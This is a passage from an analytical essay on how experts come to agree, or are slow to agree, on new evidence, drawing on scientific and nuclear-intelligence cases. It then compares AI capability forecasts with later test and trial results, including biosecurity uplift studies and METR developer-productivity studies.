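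Hundreds of papers on polywater followed. Theorists calculated structures for the molecule, and other laboratories confirmed its strange properties. One scientist warned in *Nature* that if polywater escaped, it might turn the oceans into polywater, and called it the most dangerous material on Earth.

The laboratories got the same results because their samples were contaminated. They all made polywater in glass or quartz tubes, which released impurities into the water, and they could make only tiny amounts, too little for most chemical tests. In 1970 Denis Rousseau and Sergio Porto analysed samples and found them full of salts and other substances. Rousseau then showed that his own sweat had a very similar spectrum. Derjaguin conceded in 1973 that impurities explained the results.

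Scientists rejected cold fusion much faster. On 23 March 1989, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a simple electrochemical cell. The news shocked scientists, as Malmgren, Diermeier and colleagues recall in *Efficiently achieving consensus by using your time wisely*. By early May, several well-equipped laboratories had reported that they could not reproduce the result. The claim was at least as exciting as polywater, but it predicted radiation that other physicists knew how to measure.

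### Famous cases and hindsight

These episodes are a poor guide to how often experts accept discoveries late, because people remember them for being unusual. Suppose specialists dismiss a thousand unconventional ideas and ten turn out to be right. Historians write about the ten and rarely mention the other 990, so their readers conclude that specialists are usually wrong to dismiss such ideas. People also forget cases of prompt agreement. Physicists accepted X-rays within weeks of hearing about them, but people rarely cite this as an example of good expert judgment.

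Even the remembered cases of late acceptance may be weaker than they look. Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017) checked the first ten names on a popular list of scientists who were ridiculed by colleagues and later vindicated, and found the claims not very convincing. Radomski and colleagues think that a whole field rarely abandons or ignores the better theory, and that more often some scientists keep defending it, which leads to a controversy.

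Hindsight also makes the lag look longer, because someone who knows the answer can pick out the early evidence that pointed to it. The table gives an early and a late date by which a reasonable person might say the evidence was sufficient.

| Conclusion | Early date | Late date | Agreement | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continents move | 1937, a book-length survey of the geological evidence | 1966, magnetic stripes | About 1968 | 2 to 31 years |
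| Bacteria cause most ulcers | 1984, bacteria found in patients | 1993, blinded trial | 1994 | 1 to 10 years |
| CFCs cause the ozone hole | October 1986, chlorine compounds detected from the ground | September 1987, aircraft flights | March 1988 | 6 to 17 months |
| COVID-19 is airborne | May 2020, choir report | September 2020, live virus in air | April 2021, WHO guidance | 7 to 11 months |

For continental drift and the bacterial cause of ulcers, most of the apparent lag depends on when one starts counting. Later starting dates are generally fairer, because they allow for the doubts that people had at the time. In 1969 polywater, which was later disproved, had a spectrum, a theory and confirmation from several laboratories. Under a standard loose enough to accept drift in 1937, polywater would probably have been accepted too. The COVID-19 lag depends less on the starting date, and the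 WHO took at least seven months during an emergency.

Geologists lost only time by waiting, because the continents were the same in 1966 as in 1912. AI developers replace their models within months, so even with a lag as short as the WHO's, a model could be replaced before experts agree about it. On the other hand, testers can run a model again in an afternoon, while ulcer researchers had to wait a year to see which patients relapsed.

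### What ended the delays

In the drift, ulcer and ozone cases, agreement came soon after a measurement for which the rival explanations had predicted different results. The accepted value for the speed of light changed when navigation and surveying gave wrong distances. Scientists could check these results or make similar measurements themselves, so they did not need to trust whoever produced the results. The choir outbreak did less to bring agreement, perhaps because the WHO's advisers could still attribute it to droplets.

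The people who made experts reconsider often came from outside the specialty or used equipment built for something else. Wegener was a meteorologist, Warren was a pathologist, and the navy had paid for ocean surveys to help it find submarines. Outsiders had less reason to stop looking when a result matched the accepted view.

A public statement by many experts partly worked in one case. The open letter on COVID-19 contained little that the WHO had not already heard privately from the scientists who wrote it, yet the WHO responded within days. This looks like one of the triggers that the theories of silence predict, in which people respond when they see how many others agree. But the WHO went only as far as "cannot be ruled out", and took nine more months to change its guidance.

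The conversion or death of a respected leader was not decisive in any of these cases. Ewing's opposition did not stop his own laboratory from helping to establish plate tectonics. Respected leaders may matter more in starting a mistaken agreement. Derjaguin's standing helped persuade Western chemists to take polywater seriously. A striking spectrum in a leading journal then strengthened belief in polywater, much as the magnetic stripes had strengthened belief in plate tectonics. However, the stripes were recorded by different ships over different oceans, while the polywater samples all came from the same kind of tube.

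## Government judgments about other countries' weapons

Unlike the scientists who argued about continental drift or the cause of ulcers, people who judge foreign weapons usually can't publish what they find, and the country they are watching often tries to mislead them. In four cases, transcripts, declassified papers and official inquiries now show much of what the experts knew at the time.

### Farm Hall, August 1945

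In the summer of 1945 the Allies held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. The group included Otto Hahn, who had helped discover nuclear fission, and Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist in Germany's wartime uranium project.

Shortly before dinner on 6 August, the British officer in charge told Hahn that the BBC had reported the use of an atomic bomb, and Hahn told the others at dinner. *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) prints part of the conversation that followed. Heisenberg asked whether the report had mentioned uranium. When the others said no, he decided that the weapon had nothing to do with atoms and that some amateur in America had bluffed the authorities. Hahn said they would bet on Heisenberg's suggestion. Paul Harteck, by contrast, immediately described a workable way to make a bomb, by running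 a reactor and extracting a new element from its fuel.

The German physicists stopped doubting the news when they heard the official announcement at nine o'clock. They still had no physical evidence, but the announcement came from a government and described a vast industrial project. In the *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, from German History in Documents and Images, Heisenberg says that 180,000 people worked on the project, and Harteck says this is a hundred times more than Germany had. They were soon debating how the Americans had separated the uranium.

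Their doubts had come from their own failure. Gottstein recounts that by 1941 Heisenberg had concluded that a bomb was possible in principle but beyond Germany's means in wartime, and probably beyond its enemies' too. When Hahn asked that night for the most important number, how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, Heisenberg admitted that he had "never worked it out", because he had never believed anyone could get the material pure.

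Heisenberg then improvised an answer. Splitting the atoms in a kilogram of uranium takes about 80 rounds of doubling, and he thought a neutron travels about 6 centimetres between collisions. A random path of 80 steps covers about √80 × 6, or 54 centimetres, so he proposed a ball of that radius. He estimated that it would weigh about a ton, but a ball that size would weigh about 13 tons. Bernstein and Cassidy point out that the method was also wrong. Eight days later he presented the outline of a proper calculation. He could probably have done it during the war, but he had seen little reason to work out the size of a bomb he thought nobody could build.

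Hahn's deference to Heisenberg looks a little like an information cascade. But most of the others had worked on the same failed project and had their own reasons for doubt.

The physicists' recollections changed almost as quickly as their opinions. That evening Heisenberg recalled that, about a year earlier, an official had asked him about a rumoured American threat to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden, and that he had answered "with complete conviction" that it was not possible. The next day he said he had told an SS officer in July 1944 that an American bomb was absolutely possible. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a younger colleague, was already saying that the physicists had failed because they had not wanted to succeed, though Hahn said he didn't believe it.

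### The first Soviet test, August 1949

In July 1948 the director of the CIA told President Truman that a Soviet atomic test by mid-1950 was "remotely possible" and that the most probable date was mid-1953. An interagency estimate a year later kept the 1953 date. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

Burr (2009) shows that CIA agents had learned that factories in the Soviet zone of Germany were making purified calcium, which chemists use to extract uranium metal, but the office that wrote the estimates did not consider this. The analysts also didn't know how deeply Soviet spies had penetrated the American bomb project. The spying saved the Soviets a year or two.

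The US Air Force had begun flying aircraft with filters over the North Pacific to catch radioactive dust, rather than relying on the forecast. On 3 September a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska brought back a radioactive filter. The filter triggered the detection system's 112th alert, and all 111 earlier alerts had natural causes, such as earthquakes.

More flights collected more samples, and several groups examined the evidence:

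- Tracerlab, an Air Force contractor, analysed the dust, and the Air Force sent a separate sample to the Los Alamos laboratory.
- The US Navy found fission products in rainwater.
- Britain flew its own sampling missions north of Scotland after an American tip-off.
- The US Weather Bureau traced the winds back to an explosion between 27 and 29 August.

These checks were not fully independent, since a Los Alamos chemist had helped Tracerlab improve its methods. But the groups used different samples, and contamination in one laboratory could not have explained all the results.

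Analysts could also use the dust to tell a bomb from a leaking reactor. A reactor makes radioactive products over months, while a bomb makes them all at once, so all of a bomb's products should give the same date. For example, a sample might hold a sixteenth of the amount a bomb would have made of an isotope with a three-day half-life, and about three-quarters of the amount for an isotope with a 30-day half-life. Both fractions imply an explosion 12 days earlier.

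The Air Force then had a panel review the findings. Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, chaired it, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first bombs, took part. The panel endorsed the findings in a letter of 20 September, which the chief of staff enclosed with the U.S. Air Force's *Long Range Detection of Atomic Explosions* (1949). Also on 20 September, CIA analysts issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. Foreign Policy recounts that their director had already told Truman about abnormal radioactivity on 9 September. Truman announced the explosion on 23 September, less than three weeks after the first radioactive filter.

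Some officials remained unconvinced. HistoryCentral describes Truman as very sceptical before the panel met, and his announcement mentioned an "atomic explosion" but not a bomb. In January 1953, days after he left office, he told a reporter he was still not convinced that the Soviet Union had a working bomb, although it had tested two more by then. The CIA's director told Congress that his agency had been wrong by only "a few months", but that was true only of the earliest date the agency had thought a Soviet bomb possible.

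### The Vela flash, September 1979

Early on 22 September 1979, an American satellite called Vela 6911 recorded a double flash in an area 3,000 miles across that included the South Atlantic and the southern tip of Africa. A nuclear explosion in the air makes a double flash because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball, which then shines again for longer. The National Security Archive's *The Vela Incident* (2006) notes that Vela satellites had detected 41 earlier double flashes, and that later data had confirmed each one as a nuclear explosion.

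On track records alone, the Soviet test should have been the doubtful case. A simple way to estimate the chance that an alert is real is to add one success and one failure to the record of past alerts. This gives the 112th alert in 1949 a 1 in 113 chance of being real, and the Vela flash a 42 in 43 chance. The method is crude, since false alarms from earthquakes are weak evidence about radioactive dust. Still, it helps explain why intelligence officers trusted the satellite, and it shows how much the laboratory work of 1949 achieved.

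In 1979 nobody could find radioactive dust from the suspected nuclear explosion. Air Force planes returned with none, and radioactivity in New Zealand rainwater turned out to be contamination. The satellite that recorded the suspected explosion was also ten years old and past its design life. Its two light sensors differed in sensitivity, but the ratio of their readings should have been about the same for every explosion. During the second flash, the ratio was different. One explanation was that the light came from something close to the satellite, which would register differently on each sensor.

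The CIA first asked three scientists, who found the signals consistent with a nuclear explosion. One of them, the physicist Richard Garwin, wrote that he would bet two to one that there had been a nuclear test, but he also suggested that sceptical experts look for other causes (Burr and Cohen, 2016, *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*). The White House then appointed a panel of eight scientists, including Garwin, under Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In May 1980 the panel concluded that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion. It thought the signal was more likely sunlight reflecting off debris thrown up when a tiny meteoroid hit the satellite.

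Most of the intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories that studied the flash disagreed with the panel. The CIA put the probability of a test at "90% plus". The Naval Research Laboratory traced underwater sounds to the Prince Edward Islands, south-east of South Africa. Its full report came out after the panel had finished, but the laboratory's director later said he had briefed the panel on the findings.

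The two sides had partly answered different questions. The White House had asked its panel to consider whether a natural event or a fault could have produced the signal. In the same months, according to the Wilson Center, the National Security Council asked the intelligence agencies to assume there had been a nuclear explosion, and they mostly considered who might be responsible. Cohen and Burr's *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery* describes a 2019 meeting at which participants compared memories. A former laboratory analyst recalled Ruina saying in 1985 that his panel had thought both a meteoroid and a bomb unlikely. When the analyst asked why the panel never listed probabilities that added up to one, Ruina replied that his job had been to see whether there was any explanation other than a bomb. Richard Muller, another panel member, said this did not represent the rest of the panel.

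Without such a list, even low probabilities are hard to interpret. The Defense Intelligence Agency calculated that a single meteoroid had less than one chance in 100 billion of producing the signal. That is strong evidence against a meteoroid, but much weaker evidence against a fault in the ageing satellite. The agency also noted that a disturbance in the upper atmosphere had at most a 2% chance of coinciding with the flash. But analysts had searched many records for anything unusual. If they had searched 20 unrelated records, the chance of finding at least one coincidence that rare would have been 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

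"Not proven" was a politically convenient answer because the obvious suspects were South Africa and Israel, and President Carter had just negotiated a peace treaty between Israel and Egypt. A Defense Intelligence Agency official called the panel's report a "whitewash". Muller denied that there was political pressure and said the panel's members had all believed at first that there had been a test, then changed their minds as they examined the data. At the 2019 meeting, John Despres, a former CIA officer, said nobody needed to apply pressure because the evidence could not meet the standard of proof for taking action. Someone who thought a test was 80% likely could honestly have agreed with either side, depending on whether they were asked what had probably happened or what the United States could prove.

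Later research has strengthened the case for a test. Wright and De Geer (2017) re-examined the double flash in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*. In a companion article with the same main title, De Geer and Wright (2018) argued that radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep fitted fallout from a small explosion that day. For the underwater sounds, they had to rely on letters and reports describing data that the government still kept secret. Space.com's *The Vela Incident* (2026) cites a 2022 study of satellite ozone readings that also suggested a blast. A test now looks more likely than not, but the question remains open, and in 2019 Muller put the probability "as close to zero as it gets". Official confirmation seems unlikely soon. Neither the United States nor Israel formally acknowledges that Israel has nuclear weapons, according to Egypt Independent's *60 years of denial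 about Israel’s nuclear weapons program* (2026).

### Iraq, 2002

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was "reconstituting its nuclear weapons program". The United States invaded the following March. Searchers found no active programmes, and the only chemical weapons they found dated from before 1991.

The Senate Intelligence Committee investigated for a year and found that the estimate's main judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting" (Kerr, 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). All 17 members, from both parties, approved the committee's report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq ‘Failures’ Condemned*. A presidential commission, usually called the WMD Commission, examined the same estimate and reported in 2005.

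One fault the Senate committee found was "layering", in which analysts built new assessments on earlier ones without carrying forward the earlier uncertainty. The chemical weapons estimate shows how this can happen. Satellites photographed tanker trucks of a type associated with chemical weapons. Analysts took the trucks as a sign that Iraq was moving such weapons, and the movements as a sign that it had started making them again. If three such steps were each 80% likely given that the previous one was right, someone who treated the first two conclusions as facts would report 80% for the third, although the chance that all three were right would be 0.8³, or about 51%.

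Analysts thought activity at suspect sites had increased, but the commission found that American satellites had also begun photographing those sites more often. Twice as many photographs will show roughly twice as many trucks, even if Iraq changes nothing.

Several reports could also depend on one unreliable person. Almost all the information about mobile biological weapons laboratories came from German intelligence's interviews with an Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already identified a supporting source as a fabricator but did not withdraw his report.

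Even good physical evidence didn't settle whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which CIA analysts thought were for enriching uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were probably for ordinary rockets, and were right. The 2002 US intelligence estimate recorded their dissent but adopted the majority view.

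The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that officials removed more of the uncertainty in their public statements by dropping caveats and probabilities. It quotes Lord Butler, who led the British inquiry, as saying that a government dossier may have left readers thinking there was "fuller and firmer intelligence" than there was. The Senate committee found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgments, though its senior Democrat, John Rockefeller, argued that the officials' alarming speeches were themselves a form of pressure.

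### Evidence, checking and fear of error

| Case | Physical evidence | Independent checks | Error people feared more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm Hall | None that the physicists could examine | None | Falling for a bluff |
| Soviet test | Radioactive dust and rain | Several laboratories, with different samples | Missing a test |
| Vela flash | One satellite's signal, with disputed sounds and traces of iodine | Many reviews, mostly of the same signal | At the White House, a false accusation; in the agencies, a missed test |
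| Iraq | Photographs and tubes, but much of the case came from informants | UN inspectors, after the estimate | Missing a weapon |

The last column is partly guesswork, but it fits how people treated missing evidence. The White House panel treated the absence of fallout as evidence against a nuclear test. In Iraq, analysts often took a lack of evidence of weapons as a sign that Iraq was hiding them. They had badly underestimated its nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and did not want to repeat the mistake. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no stockpiles in nearly four months, but the invasion went ahead.

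The 1949 judgment was the only one based on physical evidence that several laboratories could check using separate samples, and it was both fast and right. The physicists at Farm Hall also reached the right answer quickly, but they could not have detected a well-made official lie. The number of experts who agreed was a poor guide to whether a judgment was right. Many agencies endorsed the Iraq estimate, while the Energy Department's few specialists were right about the tubes.

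People judging AI systems can make most of the same mistakes. A laboratory that fails to get a dangerous ability out of a model may conclude, as Heisenberg did, that nobody else could. Ten reviews of one company's test results all rely on the same evidence. A developer risks layering whenever it clears a new model because it is only slightly better than the last one, which the developer cleared for the same reason. If testers search harder each year, they will find more alarming behaviour even in models that have not changed.

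Unlike the analysts who studied the Vela flash, AI evaluators can repeat their observations. A developer can give the same model to two outside laboratories and let each test it without seeing the other's results, much as the Air Force did with its radioactive dust. But no test result can show that a model would "significantly help" a novice build a weapon as directly as the dust showed that a bomb had exploded.

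AI assessments also differ in who holds the evidence. The Soviet Union and Iraq concealed their weapons work from the governments judging it, whereas an AI company usually judges its own model. The company has far better access to the evidence than a foreign intelligence agency would, but it also decides what outsiders see, and it has to pay for safeguards if the model is judged to have crossed the threshold. The historical cases are more comparable when a government has to judge an unreleased model in another country.

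## What experts predicted about AI and what tests then showed

Since 2022, researchers have asked experts for numerical forecasts of what AI would be able to do and by when, then compared the forecasts with results. Experts can't revise these forecasts afterwards, the way the physicists at Farm Hall revised their recollections, so the comparison shows whether experts expect too little or too much of AI. Many of the surveys also include superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, who may know little about AI.

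A wrong forecast can cause a lag, since evaluators who expect an ability in the 2030s have little reason to test for it in 2025. The forecast is not itself a lag, because it comes before the evidence exists.

### A virology test passed years early

The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a person or an AI model can troubleshoot virology experiments. Its questions combine text and images, and experts wrote them in the technical language of the field. The test can only rule out the ability to guide a novice through an experiment, so a high score does not show that a model has it.

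In 2025, researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when a model would match the best of five teams of virologists on this test. Most expected it after 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

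The institute learned this by working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, to measure how well virologists did on the same questions. Until someone made that comparison, no one could tell from a model's score whether the model had caught up with the experts. Part of the delay in recognising the ability therefore came from missing test data, which a few teams of virologists could provide.

The experts also estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising fivefold to 1.5% if a model matched the top virologists. They had predicted that this was years away, but a model could already do it, so one might have expected much higher risk estimates in the next survey.

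### Novices in a real laboratory

The best test of what such scores mean was a trial that summer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Active Site, a non-profit organisation, had 153 people with little laboratory experience work for eight weeks. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

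The participants attempted tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells growing, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people judging the samples did not know which participants had used AI.

Only four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters beforehand what would happen:

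| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists overestimated success most and the superforecasters least, with biosecurity experts in between. There were only 17 virologists, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The last column divides one median by another and is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the virologists' main mistake was overestimating what novices could do without AI. They thought almost a third of novices would succeed without it, and that AI would raise that share by a third. After years of practice, the virologists may have forgotten how hard the techniques are to learn.

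The trial is stronger evidence against the forecast success rates than against the forecast benefit of AI. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 people would have been expected to finish, and a result as low as the actual four would almost never happen by chance. But so few people finished in either group that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%. At the actual rates, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

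AI did seem to help with smaller steps. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, versus 55% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people with AI reached the step. An analysis devised after the trial pooled all the tasks and estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

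Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why high test scores did not lead to finished work. Experts write the test questions, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a hand movement is easier to copy from a video than to learn from text.

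The participants' opinions also diverged between the second and eighth weeks. People without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it came to think it was helping less. Those without it were in much the same position as the outside forecasters, who knew how the models performed on tests but had to guess how much they would help in practice.

### Forecasts that drew together

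Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters what the trial had found, showed them one another's forecasts and asked again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the forecasts moved much closer together.

The starting figure of 0.3% is odd because it matches the earlier panel's estimate for a world in which no model had yet caught up with top virologists, although o3 had done so months before. The two panels had different members, and the second question also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion. Some respondents may not have heard about o3. The earlier panel, asked to imagine such a model in advance, may also have pictured much wider progress coming with it. Either way, experts may react less to an ability when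 it arrives than they predicted they would.

Parry and colleagues thought the extra information had helped to build consensus. But the forecasters saw a trial result at the same time as one another's opinions, which contained little new evidence. No group saw only the trial result, so nobody can say how much each contributed. In the Zurich experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, students' estimates converged after they saw one another's answers, but the group did not become significantly more accurate. The outbreak forecasts are almost impossible to check, because a year without an outbreak fits a risk of 0.2% about as well as a risk of 1%.

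Their forecasts for a repeat of the trial in 2026 were more testable. The median forecast was a 7% success rate for the group with AI, and half of the forecasts fell between 6% and 7.5%. If 77 people again had AI, only five successes would give a rate in that range. Even if the true success rate were exactly 7%, there would be a more than 80% chance of some other number of successes. Each forecaster may have been unsure, but the forecasts were much closer to one another than they were likely to be to the actual result.

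Experts had also come to agree on a result for models that were soon out of date. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, describes a newer study using eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Earlier trials by OpenAI and the RAND Corporation had found no significant benefit from older models when people planned an attack on paper. For laboratory work, the review still cites the Active Site trial. The review also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask better questions and can check the answers. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons covers people with that kind of training.

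Hands-on skill may also matter less in future, because robots can do some of the physical work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can carry out biology tasks that require software as well as knowledge, and the leading models match or exceed human experts on it. In one check, an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA successfully.

### Scores on computer-based tests

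The virology forecast was one of many that underestimated how fast AI would progress. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 specialists and superforecasters made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across this question and three others about test scores, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and specialists gave them 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

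The forecasters underestimated progress in all four cases, but all four depended on how fast language models improved, so the misses are closer to one surprise than to four. The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median specialist predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The forecasters were therefore not simply cautious about new technology.

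Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple formula that continued the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but still no better than the formula. This is a reason to be cautious about overriding a trend because of expert opinion, though a formula of this kind can't anticipate a change of direction.

People who follow AI closely have done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of 421 people, most of whom reported some professional or academic experience in AI. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were close on several tests:

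| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing faults in software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Some of those who guessed low on Cybench had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, so their guesses were partly about what companies would disclose rather than what the models could do.

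The same problem affects another of the survey's results. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological, chemical and similar weapons from medium to high during 2025, and it did. The respondents clearly misjudged what OpenAI would do. Epoch AI concludes that they also underestimated how much AI could help non-experts, but that is much less certain. A company can raise a rating because it cannot rule out the danger, and the one large laboratory trial that year found no significant uplift.

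### A panel overtaken by events

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry figures and superforecasters through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel's short-term forecasts about AI have also tended to be too low. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey that closed on 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

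That jump was smaller than it sounds. A reader commenting on the institute's post noted that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while earlier models had solved one each and three different problems in total. On such a short test, a few extra solutions can shift a forecast from 2026 to 2030.

A larger measure gave a similar result in spring 2026. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task that the model completes 80% of the time, measured in hours of expert human work. When LEAP's eighth survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, 18 days later and with the survey still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The gain over the previous record was more than four-fifths of the gain that the median expert had predicted by the end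 of the year.

In February 2026, the panel's median superforecaster also expected AI to beat skilled human forecasters on a test called ForecastBench by 2028. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July the institute judged that AI had probably already matched them. De Neufville, himself a forecaster, had written a year earlier that the best models could not compete with the best people, but he changed his mind too.

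The panel has raised its expectations slightly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers the same people gave nine months apart, using a ten-point scale of how much a technology changes society. Experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose by 0.2 points and superforecasters' by 0.4. Such small changes can be reasonable, because someone can be surprised by a test score and still doubt that the advance will change society.

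One of LEAP's questions also mixes up what AI can do with what experts recognise it can do. The panel's experts gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Their median date for that agreement, if it happens, was 2050. The question defines the technology in detail, but the answer depends on the panel's opinion. A forecaster who expected such a system in 2040, followed by ten years of argument about it, should answer 2050. Newspapers that report 2050 as the experts' date for the technology are therefore reporting its expected arrival date plus the expected delay before the panel agrees that it exists.

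### Reading a company's decision as evidence

In LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the panel gave a 50% chance that, by 2030, the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, some of the forecasters who expected an early restriction treated Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that AI had reached a dangerous threshold.

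Anthropic had seen test results that outsiders hadn't, so its decision to withhold the model was some evidence that the model was dangerous. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely Anthropic was to withhold a dangerous model compared with a safer one, which outsiders had to guess. If it would have withheld a dangerous model 90% of the time and a safer one only 30% of the time, the decision triples the odds of danger (0.9/0.3). If it would have withheld the safer one 60% of the time, perhaps to save computing power or attract attention, the odds rise by only half (0.9/0.6).

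Every forecaster saw the same decision, so those who raised their estimates because of it added no evidence to Anthropic's own, however many there were. Other panellists thought companies' voluntary restraint made government action less necessary, and predicted a later date.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Even people who use AI every day can misjudge how much it helps. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks they needed to do, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers thought it had saved them roughly a fifth of their time, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points.

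METR began a larger study that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% among ten of the original developers and by 4% among the new ones, though both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have saved no time. METR considers the figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they were unwilling to do without it.

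Holding back tasks that AI speeds up lowers the estimated time saving. Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for 50 of them and makes no difference to the rest, for an overall saving of 25%. If she keeps 20 of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, it includes 30 of those and 50 others, and the measured saving is 30 × 50% / 80, or about 19%. As AI becomes more useful, people hold back more tasks, and the trial underestimates the saving by more.

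A 2026 reanalysis of the same data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, suggests that developers can tell where AI helps, even if they overestimate how much. It estimates a speedup of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten, compared with 6% overall. Assumptions that favoured AI gave a speedup of about 20%.

Because trials had become harder to run, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, in spring 2026. METR (2026) reports that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. Speed can overstate value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an elaborate chart. Respondents thought that in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown, AI was already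 making their work 1.3 times as valuable.

Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the earlier trial, which may have made their answers more accurate or biased them towards their employer's best-known finding. METR weakly favours the first explanation but can't tell from its survey which is right. AI companies face the same difficulty when they use staff surveys to judge whether AI is speeding up their research.

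### When experts expect too little and when too much

Experts have mostly underrated AI when predicting how soon a model would reach a given score on a computer-based test, especially when predicting several years ahead. They have overrated it when predicting how much a model would help a particular person do their work, such as growing cells or fixing familiar software. Both errors can occur in the same judgment. The biologists asked in 2025 predicted that AI would answer virology questions at expert level years later than it did, while forecasters later that year greatly overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory.

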